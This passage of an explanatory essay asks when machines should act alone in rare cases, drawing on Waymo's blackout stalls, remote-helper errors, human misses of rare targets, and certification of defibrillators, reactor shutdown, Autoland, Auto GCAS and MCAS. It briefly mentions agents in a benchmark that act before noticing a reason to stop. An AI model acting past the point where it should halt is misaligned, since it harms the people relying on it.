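At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, although Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

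The rest needed someone to fetch the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 such retrievals. It reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars. At a hearing in January, a Waymo representative said there had been a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

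The cars had recognised the unusual situation and asked for help as designed. Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the result an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, separates the two less sharply. He says a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't count as level 4, the standard category for cars that can reach a safe state without human help. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests one car at a time may not clear a jam.

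Overloading the remote workers can cause long delays. Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has per car, but suppose a team can answer 1,200 requests an hour and normally receives 1,000. If a blackout doubles the requests to 2,000 an hour, the backlog grows by 800 an hour. After 55 minutes, about 733 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait about 37 minutes.

Calibrating on ordinary days would not reveal this risk. A conformal method can keep the average number of questions low, but one event can put hundreds of machines in the same rare case and make them all ask for help at once. The payment company would face a similar surge if a large bank collapsed and thousands of suppliers changed accounts in the same week. Thieves could also cause a surge by sending enough odd requests to exhaust the reviewers. How well people decide under that pressure is a separate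 question.

Waymo now has alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars request confirmation less often. This reduces remote workers' load, but the cars then act alone more often in the rare case, which again requires evidence that they handle it well. If none of the 7,000 crossings went wrong, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 2,300 with 95% confidence. That bound would still be too optimistic, because the crossings all happened on one day in one city and remote workers had confirmed some of them.

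## Do people decide better in rare cases?

Handing merger letters to a person helps only if the person decides them better than the agent would. The clerks have seen no more of these letters than the agent has. If three clerks shared the thirty letters equally, each decided ten. A clerk who decided all ten correctly could still have a failure rate of up to 26%, by the formula used for the agent.

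Sending every change of bank account to a person creates another problem, because people are bad at finding things that seldom appear. Clerks would review 4,000 requests a year, and if ten were forged, only one request in 400 would be a forgery.

### Cancers hidden in the daily workload

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1 image in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found it with skin lesions, mammograms and road hazards.

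Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

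Frequency was not the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory cases were a test. But they would probably try harder with patients who seemed real, so low motivation is an unlikely explanation. False alarms were also somewhat less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), although that difference could be chance. If it is real, part of the explanation is that the radiologists wanted more evidence in the clinic before calling something a cancer. This is usually sensible when cancers are rare, but it is harmful when a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

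*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to people's thoughts drifting away from the task.

People miss a larger share of targets as the targets get rarer. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches in a phone game in which players inspect luggage. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection depended on how often each particular item appeared, so a player who often found common weapons could still overlook a rare one.

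These percentages describe people scanning images, so they don't apply directly to a clerk who reads a letter and phones the supplier. But expecting nothing to be wrong and losing concentration could affect people in both tasks.

### Fake threats as practice

Most attempts to help people miss fewer rare targets have failed. Wolfe and co-authors tried seven changes, including slower responses and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped, which was showing people bursts of frequent targets with feedback after each answer. This change also increased false alarms.

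Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the practice cases through the work instead. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10% of the real trials. The researchers added 50 trials that always contained a target and pointed out the target after each one. In an eye-tracking version of the experiment, the added trials raised detection in the real trials from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant change in false alarms.

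But the students got better only at finding what they had practised. When every added trial contained a T, they found more Ts but not more Os. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes like the target they had practised most, and didn't inspect more letters before giving up. For the payment company, this suggests that practice with known forgeries would help clerks catch similar ones, but might not help them catch a new kind of fraud.

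Inserting known targets may also be no better than having two people check every case. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting targets did not raise the share of targets detected above that of double screening.

Airports already test screeners by using software to add a fake weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns afterwards that it was fake, and the employer can measure how many such threats screeners detect. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports a detection rate of 88% at one European airport and examines image flaws that could affect how well the fake threats represent real ones. In a US test reported in 2015, undercover testers hid real objects and got about 95% of them past screeners. The two tests differ in almost every way, but a good score on inserted images doesn't guarantee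 a good score against someone who is trying to get through.

### Seven seconds to take the wheel

Drivers may have only seconds to decide, while clerks can take a day over a letter. In conditionally automated cars, the driver may read or watch a film but has to take over when the car signals. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. In the largest collection of experiments it describes, with 520 cases, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to start steering or braking deliberately. A car moving at 108 kilometres per hour travels about 82 metres in that time.

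Mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies, and within studies a minority of drivers usually took much longer than the rest. Researchers often allow drivers seven seconds, but some of the experiments in the review found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation after that long. Liang and colleagues calculated from the warning times recommended in various studies that, after starting to steer, drivers need another six seconds on average to complete the manoeuvre safely.

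Drivers who take over quickly don't necessarily take over well. In an experiment described in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers took over fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Some cars on the road give much less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two vehicles that alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before the vehicle left its lane.

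Experiments may also make people look quicker than they would be in a real emergency. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, which combined 129 studies, found that drivers took over faster if they had already done so earlier in the same experiment. In a rare case, most drivers would be taking over for the first time.

Drivers supervising an automated car can fail to prevent a crash even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car ahead then swerved away to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and they had been told about the system's limits. Apparently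 they saw the object but expected the car to deal with it.

### A remote helper's wrong answer

Remote helpers avoid some of these problems, because the car can wait for them. But they have other problems, such as the overload during the San Francisco blackout. Two months after the blackout, Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reported about 70 helpers on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The helpers advise the car and do not drive it. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that half of them work in the Philippines and that network delays differ between companies.

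On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a helper in Michigan whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The helper answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Nobody crashed, but six vehicles passed the bus in all, so human drivers at the scene made the same mistake.

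In this incident, the car would have done better if it hadn't asked for advice. Senator Markey's office investigated seven companies and says they all claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice, a claim it says this incident casts doubt on. But one wrong answer isn't enough to estimate how often the advice is wrong.

### Flying without hydraulics

The best argument for people comes from emergencies that nobody planned for. In July 1989, an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots without normal flight controls. The designers had thought this so unlikely that there was no procedure for it. With no relevant record to draw on, the crew used their general understanding of how aircraft fly to work out how to steer by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived the crash landing.

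People can also give themselves time to think. After an engine exploded on Qantas Flight 32 in 2010, the crew circled for about 50 minutes and worked through a long series of warnings before landing. All 469 people on board survived.

Experimental evidence suggests that experts can sense a problem before they can locate it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) showed radiologists mammograms for half a second. The radiologists distinguished women with cancer from healthy women better than chance, even when they saw only the breast without the tumour.

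However, we can't tell from famous rescues how often people succeed. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. The aircraft was still flyable, but they pulled the nose up until it stalled and didn't recognise the stall. It hit the ocean less than five minutes after they took over, killing all 228 people on board.

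General knowledge also gives people less of an advantage over machines than it did in 1989. Unlike an autopilot, a language model can reason about an unfamiliar failure, although agents like those in *AgentAbstain* often act before they notice the reason to stop.

### Emergencies that arrive on schedule

Airline pilots practise in simulators for emergencies that most will never meet in service. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested whether this training carries over to unexpected emergencies. They gave 18 airline pilots familiar emergencies, such as stalls, in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well and in similar ways when an emergency came as it does in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same emergency came unexpectedly.

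A study by Casner and other colleagues a year later found that pilots used to automation had largely kept their ability to control an aircraft by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. A person needs these skills when a machine hands over a case it can't handle.

Training can improve people's decisions in rare emergencies if the practice emergencies vary. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) trained ten pilots on unpredictable, varied problems and another ten on a predictable set. The first group did better in a surprise test where they had to apply their training to a new problem. Twenty pilots is a small sample, but the result fits the letter-search experiments, in which people improved only on what they had practised. A company that trains clerks with staged letters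 should therefore vary the frauds and not announce them.

### The same crash with another driver

Evidence that people fail in rare cases doesn't show that machines do better, because the two have to be compared on the same cases. At Waymo, Scanlon and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and simulated the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided the crash in all 52 simulations where it replaced the driver who had started it. In the 39 where it replaced the other driver, it avoided 32 crashes, made four less severe, and did not change the outcome of three.

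These figures are biased in the software's favor because they come only from reconstructions of fatal crashes, which the human drivers had by definition failed to avoid. They leave out situations that people handled and the software would not have.

A second study (Scanlon and colleagues, 2022) was fairer to people because it compared the software with a model of an ideal human driver who is sober and always watching the danger. In 16 of the reconstructed crashes that another driver had started, the ideal driver would have avoided 10 and the software 12. The ideal driver would have cut the risk of serious injury by 84% and the software by 93%. Both had the same time to react to the same event. But a difference of two crashes is too small to generalise from, Waymo ran the simulations itself, and the cases still come from a list of human failures.

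In a Swedish trial, Gommers and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI found 338 of 420 cancer cases (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it, and did not produce more false alarms.

The groups were about the same size and should have had similar numbers of cancers, so some of the 65 additional cancers in the AI group may have been ones that would otherwise have been found later or never. Only 11 fewer women in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, a difference that was not statistically significant.

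Radiologists also stayed involved throughout, so the trial tested people and AI together, not AI alone. Even for that test, observing 775 cancers took 106,000 women. At ten merger letters a year, the payment company would need 78 years to see 775 letters, and few would be forged.

### Testing the clerks

The company could stage the letters and give the same ones to the clerks and the agent. For a fair comparison, both would also need the same information and the same amount of time. If the clerks can phone the supplier, the agent needs a way to check too. If the agent must answer within a minute, it isn't comparable to a clerk who has a whole day.

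The clerks also have to see forgeries as rarely as they do in their normal work. A test in which half the letters are forged would probably make them look better than they are, as such a test did with the radiologists. The company could copy Evans and colleagues and slip staged forgeries into the daily requests, up to about 1% of the total.

This makes people much slower to test than software. Suppose one side misses 1% of forgeries and the other 2%. The company would need to test each side on about 2,300 staged forgeries to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The agent can process that many in 38 hours. The clerks would take 58 years, because they handle 4,000 requests a year and would receive 40 staged forgeries among them. In 15 months they would see 50, enough to reveal a gap as large as the radiologists' but not a small one.

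Sharing the test among 1,000 companies would shorten it from 58 years to three weeks. But the result would describe the average clerk, while each company relies on its own clerk to handle its merger letters.

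## Which rare decisions do machines already take alone, and on what evidence?

Regulators and air forces already let machines act alone in emergencies when no qualified person can respond in time, such as when a patient is in cardiac arrest or a pilot is unconscious. They sometimes do so before the machine has handled a real case. Four such machines have a fairly good record: defibrillators, a reactor shutdown system, an emergency landing system for small aircraft, and a system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground. A fifth, the MCAS flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

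### When to shock a heart

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and an electric shock can restore a normal rhythm. A flat line, or asystole, does not respond to a shock. An automated external defibrillator distinguishes such rhythms so that a bystander doesn't have to. The bystander checks that the patient is unresponsive and not breathing normally, then sticks two pads to the chest. Semi-automatic models prompt the bystander to press a button to deliver the shock, while fully automatic ones give a warning and deliver it themselves. Every minute between collapse and shock lowers survival by 7 to 10%, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's page *Avive Automated External Defibrillator (AED), Avive AED Pad Cartridge*.

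In 1997, the American Heart Association (AHA) recommended how accurate automated external defibrillators should be on each heart rhythm and how many recordings manufacturers should test. The table compares its goals with the results of the Avive, a fully automatic model that uses a neural network to recognise rhythms. The sample sizes come from the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) for another brand, the Powerheart. The results come from the Avive's own summary, which Innolitics' *Avive Automated External Defibrillator (AED) System* reproduces.

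| Rhythm | Right decision | Recordings needed | Share correct must exceed | Lower limit at 90% confidence must exceed | Avive's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | Shock | 200 | 90% | 87% | 98.9% of 274 |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | 50 | 75% | 67% | 99.0% of 101 |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | 100 | 99% | 97% | 100% of 137 |
| Other rhythms, such as atrial fibrillation | No shock | 30 | 95% | 88% | 99.3% of 288 |
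| Flat line | No shock | 100 | 95% | 92% | 100% of 105 |

These guarantees apply to each rhythm separately, so a device can't make up for errors on one by doing well on another. They also limit needless shocks more strictly than missed ones. Nobody can undo a shock, but a device that misses a rhythm can usually analyse the heart again after a couple of minutes of chest compressions.

The required samples are small. For "other rhythms", thirty recordings without an error are enough, the same number as the payment company's merger letters. They show with 90% confidence that the device needlessly shocks at most 7.4% of such rhythms, below the 12% the goal allows. The AHA can accept such a loose limit partly because the bystander has already ruled out most people with a working heartbeat. That check matters because the FDA lists a shock that stops a working heart among the possible harms.

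The FDA approved the Avive in October 2022, before it went on sale in any country. The final test used only one recording per person, which removes one source of dependence between cases. The summary gives a lower confidence limit of 100% for the two rhythms on which the device made no errors, which no finite sample can support. The exact limits are 98.3% for normal rhythms and 97.8% for flat lines, so the device still meets both goals.

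Evidence from real rescues is more mixed. Powerheart's manufacturer collected recordings from 1999 to 2016, and in the 4,878 usable analyses the devices met all five goals. However, the collection included only 58 recordings of rapid ventricular tachycardia. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) reviewed cardiac arrests in Boston from 1995 to 1997. The devices recognised only 81.0% of shockable rhythms and left 99.9% of other rhythms alone, although operators caused some of the errors.

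Chest compressions also make analysis difficult because they disturb the signal, and the AHA set its goals for clean signals. *Deep Learning Strategy for Sliding ECG Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* tested a neural network on five-second stretches of signal. While compressions continued, it recognised 87.8% of ventricular fibrillation and 90.6% of flat lines, short of both goals. After a pause of one to two seconds, it met every goal tested. A device tested in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* met the goals overall, but its analysis during compressions correctly classified only 86.5% of flat lines.

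The standard sets no goals for children, so *Automated external defibrillator*, a 2025 study of pediatric cardiac arrests, used the goals for the general population.

Defibrillation can also fail for reasons other than a misread heart rhythm. The FDA's Powerheart summary covers 19 deaths reported between January 2014 and August 2016. The manufacturer attributed 11 to users who had not removed the pads properly from their liner, five to users who pressed the shock button too early, and three to damaged speakers. A fully automatic model has no shock button, but a person still has to attach the pads.

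### Five thousand simulated reactor emergencies

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a computer system that shuts the reactor down when sensor readings cross set limits. Engineers call a situation that requires a shutdown a demand, and they wanted the system to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. By the zero-failure formula, showing this with 99% confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure. At ten real demands a year, that would take 460 years. Engineers therefore tested the final version of the system on 5,000 simulated demands (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020, *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*).

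Simulation works unusually well for testing shutdown systems. Physics and plant records help engineers estimate which faults, such as pump failures and coolant leaks, occur and how often. The system resets after every shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next. The right response is also easy to determine, because every simulated case requires a shutdown.

The test did not measure needless shutdowns, so a system that never let the reactor run would have passed. Sizewell B limits needless shutdowns by requiring two of its four channels of sensors and logic to agree before the system acts (Betts and Welbourne, 1992, *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*).

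The bound of 1 in 1,000 is also an average over all demands. If 1 demand in 100 came from a large coolant leak, about 50 of the 5,000 tests would involve one. Passing all 50 would show, with 99% confidence, only that the system fails in at most 8.8% of such leaks.

The station has a second protection system that uses no computers, according to Hansard (1989), the record of the British parliament. But one cause may disable several parts at once, and Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell \`B´ reactor protection system*, report that such failures, rather than random ones, limited the reliability the engineers could claim.

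Brian Wichmann, acting chairman of a group on safety-critical software, questioned in The Independent whether anyone could depend on software with 100,000 lines of code. The station's control manager replied that the safety case did not depend on perfect software.

It's not entirely clear how much the 5,000 tests counted towards approval. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) describe a test with the same numbers at an unnamed reactor. They say the operator volunteered the test and the licence rested on qualitative arguments, but Bishop and Povyakalo describe Sizewell B's test as part of a confidence-building programme that the regulator required.

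Littlewood and Wright also ask what should happen if the system fails during the test. Resetting its record to zero after a repair sounds cautious, but it ignores what the failure revealed. Even software that nobody repairs will eventually pass if it gets enough attempts. They start with no preference between failure rates and calculate how many further clean demands the repaired system needs:

- After a failure on the very first demand, it needs 6,634.
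- After a failure on the 1,000th, it needs 5,635.
- After a failure on the 2,033rd, it needs 4,602, the same as in their original test.
- After a failure on the 4,602nd, it needs only 2,033.

An early failure suggests poor software, but a long run without failures is still some evidence of reliability, even if a failure eventually follows. The calculation assumes that the repair doesn't introduce a new fault.

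The developers of a later British reactor design proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and perhaps 50,000 on a simulator, according to *GDA Issue GI-UKEPR-CI-02* from ONR, the nuclear regulator. If all 50,000 simulator tests passed, they would support a claim, with 99% confidence, of at most about 1 failure in 10,900 demands. British inspectors have treated 1 in 10,000 as roughly the best claim anyone can justify for a computer-based system.

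### Landing without a pilot

Garmin's Autoland takes over a small aircraft when the pilot can't fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it starts by itself when the pilot seems unresponsive. It chooses a runway, announces the emergency by radio, lands and brakes. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, approved it on three types of aircraft in 2020, according to King Air Magazine, and more than 1,700 aircraft now carry it.

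When the FAA approved Autoland, it had landed aircraft only in tests and demonstrations, never in a real emergency. These can be quite realistic, because an aircraft handles the same way whether or not its pilot is conscious, and a test pilot can simulate an unconscious one by keeping both hands off the controls. It's harder to reproduce everything else that might accompany a real emergency, such as a failed radio, ice or a frightened passenger who presses the wrong button.

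The first real use came on 20 December 2025, more than five years later. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. Autoland activated automatically, and after some confusion the pilots decided to monitor it instead of switching it off, according to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. The plane landed safely near Denver.

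A single success is almost no statistical evidence, because by the zero-failure formula it rules out only failure rates above 95%. Autoland was also designed mainly for pilot incapacitation, and AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) notes that neither pilot was incapacitated. The system's automated messages had reported pilot incapacitation, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. Landing was still a sensible response to the loss of pressure. Two conscious pilots could have taken over if the system had made a mistake, a safeguard that may be absent in the next emergency.

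### Pulling up at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Engineers gave the F-16 six warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, an engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Warnings can't help an unconscious pilot, and pilots found the early ones so annoying that they ignored them or switched them off.

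The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control instead. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't respond to a prompt, it rolls the aircraft upright and climbs at 5 g, according to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's combat arm. Then it returns control to the pilot, who can also override it.

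*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains that the system's designers ranked avoiding unwanted activations above saving the aircraft. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that interrupted them, as they did its predecessors. Waiting until the last moment to act also makes the decision easier. Ten seconds before impact, many pilots would still pull up by themselves, but when barely enough time remains to recover, there are few harmless explanations for the dive. The drawback is that the system can't save the aircraft from some late or unusual dives.

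AFRL credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 and says it can prevent 98% of these crashes. The 98% must depend on flight tests and analysis, because even with no failures in service, 11 saves would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails less than 24% of the time. A count of saves also leaves out unwanted activations, the designers' main concern. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes years of changes to altitude buffers and path predictions that aimed to widen the protection while reducing these activations.

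### The assumption about pilots in MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. Airline pilots rarely fly with the nose very high relative to the oncoming air, but when they do, these engines tend to lift the nose further, so pulling it up takes less force than the rules require. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. If a sensor showed a steep angle while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

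The argument for approving it ran roughly as follows:

1. A false sensor reading could make MCAS push the nose down when it shouldn't.
2. Pilots would recognise this within seconds, pull back, correct the tail's position and, if necessary, switch off its motor.
3. An unwanted activation in normal flight was therefore only a "major" failure, not a "catastrophic" one.
4. Certification rules allow a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, so MCAS could rely on a single sensor.

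The limit for a catastrophic failure is once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. The assumption about pilots therefore allowed a failure rate 10,000 times higher.

That assumption was wrong, and Boeing's tests were unlikely to expose the error. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's engineers had simulated the tail movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it. In a real aircraft, the same fault also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so pilots had to find one problem among several alarms. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after they corrected it. During development, Boeing had raised the maximum tail movement per activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

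Boeing had a warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and found the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by a US House committee.

In October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew countered it repeatedly before they lost control. All 189 people on board died. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the tail motor and landed safely. In March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

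The revised MCAS compares readings from two sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep. It can't move the tail further than pilots can counteract by pulling back. With these changes, the aircraft's safety depends much less on how quickly pilots identify a fault.

### What the successful systems have in common

| System | Rare case and action | Main tests before use | Protection against acting wrongly | Fallback |
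|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator | Cardiac arrest: shock or don't | Recordings of each rhythm | Strict limits on needless shocks | Chest compressions and another analysis |
| Sizewell B | Reactor fault: shut down | 5,000 simulated demands | Two of four channels must agree | Second system without computers |
| Autoland | Pilot can't fly: land | Test and demonstration landings | A conscious pilot can switch it off | None if nobody on board can fly |
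| Auto GCAS | Imminent crash: roll upright and climb | Flight tests | Comes before saving the aircraft; pilot override | The pilot, if conscious |
| MCAS, original version | Nose too high: push it down | Simulated tail movements without the sensor fault | A limit that assumed quick recovery by pilots | The pilots |

All four successful systems handle emergencies that engineers can stage or record, and each has only a few possible actions. But MCAS had only one action, and Boeing staged its failure in testing too. Having few actions makes a system easier to test, but doesn't ensure that the tests use the right conditions.

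The cost of doing nothing separates MCAS from the others more clearly. A patient in ventricular fibrillation will almost certainly die without a shock, and an aircraft seconds from the ground will crash. If MCAS had done nothing, the aircraft would usually just have been harder to handle at steep angles. It's worth acting when the probability that action is needed exceeds

cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of doing nothing).

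Even an imperfect system can do much more good than harm when inaction is nearly always fatal, but it needs near-certain evidence before acting when inaction would do little harm. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, could move the tail based on one faulty sensor, although the potential harm was far larger than the benefit.

The successful systems also have no opponent trying to defeat them. Neither the terrain on a system's map nor the heart rhythm monitored by a defibrillator changes in order to deceive the system. Faults can still mislead the sensors, but they don't adapt when engineers improve the system.

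Five cases can't establish a general rule, especially since four of them are known successes. Other approvals may have had the same features and failed.

### Can learned systems earn the same trust?

The Avive defibrillator is good evidence that a learned system can be certified to act alone in rare cases. Its neural network had to meet the same performance goals as hand-written software and exceeded them all. These tests measure only what a system does, so how it works matters less than whether the test recordings are representative. The payment company could test its agent the same way, on staged letters.

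The company can also limit which actions its agent can take. Baheri and Wei's filter does this from outside the model, so the agent doesn't need to understand why an action is forbidden.

A counterargument is that the Avive's task was narrow before anyone trained a network for it. Doctors had already divided heart rhythms into a short list and agreed on the right response to most of them. Nobody has such a list for merger letters or city streets. Rescuers perform chest compressions at nearly every cardiac arrest, yet the network tested during them missed two goals, which shows how much even a familiar disturbance can matter. In an open setting, the disturbance may be one no tester has thought of.

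Many open settings also lack an action that is reliably safe. Shutting down a reactor is nearly always safe, but the Cruise car in San Francisco further harmed a pedestrian by pulling over, and Waymo's stationary cars blocked firefighters. Systems in these settings have to choose among several actions, each right in some rare cases and dangerous in others.

Each argument seems right about some decisions, and the payment agent makes both kinds. Suppose delaying a genuine redirection costs $500, while making a wrong one costs $500,000, as before. Redirecting is then worthwhile only if the chance of forgery is below about 1 in 1,000. Thirty letters are too few to show that the chance is that low, and thieves will keep looking for letters that fool the agent.

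Holding a suspicious payment needs much weaker evidence, because a needless hold costs only $500. The company can also measure needless holds quickly, since nearly all of its 4,000 yearly requests to change an account are genuine. If the agent handled 299 genuine requests, about four weeks' worth, without a needless hold, the company could be 95% confident that the agent holds at most 1% of such requests. The company could then stage forgeries to test whether the agent stops known types of fraud.

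The company would still have to test the holds under the faults that would cause them in practice. A corrupted supplier database, for example, might make the agent freeze hundreds of payments at once, then freeze them again whenever a clerk releases them.

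## What evidence should be enough to let a system act alone in a rare case?

Thirty clean letters support a bound of 9.5% on the payment agent's failure rate. Whether that is low enough depends on how much damage a mistake would do and what would happen to the letter if the agent didn't act. Regulators of aircraft, industrial plants and cars have had to make similar judgements, and only some of them express those judgements as numbers.

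### One in a billion flight hours

The MCAS case involved two of the limits that US rules set for airliner failures. The rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours and a major one once in 100,000. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) calls the stricter limit "extremely improbable". It also sets a limit between the two, about once in 10 million hours, for a "hazardous" failure, which could kill or seriously injure a few people.

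The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Checking the combined total for every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that the systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways and allowed each a rate of one per billion flight hours.

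The limit therefore applies separately to each kind of failure, but not to each kind of situation. The FAA guidance still protects rare situations in two ways. If a failure matters only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the manufacturer shouldn't average its risk over the whole flight. And if the aircraft is designed to land in dense fog, the manufacturer should usually calculate the risk as if fog were certain. By the same reasoning, the payment company could not excuse a high failure rate on merger letters because they make up only 1 decision in 100,000. The protection is incomplete, because for some other conditions the FAA lets manufacturers multiply the risk by an accepted probability that the condition occurs.

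The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so aircraft manufacturers check the requirements, design and software instead of testing for a billion hours. The checks are more rigorous where an error would do more harm. A calculated failure probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Too many factors affect an emergency evacuation for the FAA to rely on probabilities, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for equipment such as emergency lighting.

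IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, also sets limits on how often a safety function may fail. It defines four safety integrity levels, and engineers choose one for each safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. If the function is needed no more than once a year, the lowest level allows it to fail up to 1 time in 10, and the highest up to 1 time in 10,000. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a function meets the highest level would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. The limit applies to the average over all the times the function is needed, so a valve could meet it and still fail in every emergency of some rare kind.

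### Safety cases for driverless cars

Rules for driverless cars rely less on numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes performance requirements for different traffic scenarios, as a UK government memorandum explains, but manufacturers define their own criteria for acceptable risk. A footnote in the 2022 text suggests an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, averaged over all situations. Commenting on the draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) warned against deriving criteria from decades-old national accident data on other types of vehicle. It wanted driverless cars to do better than the recent safety record for the same kind of service.

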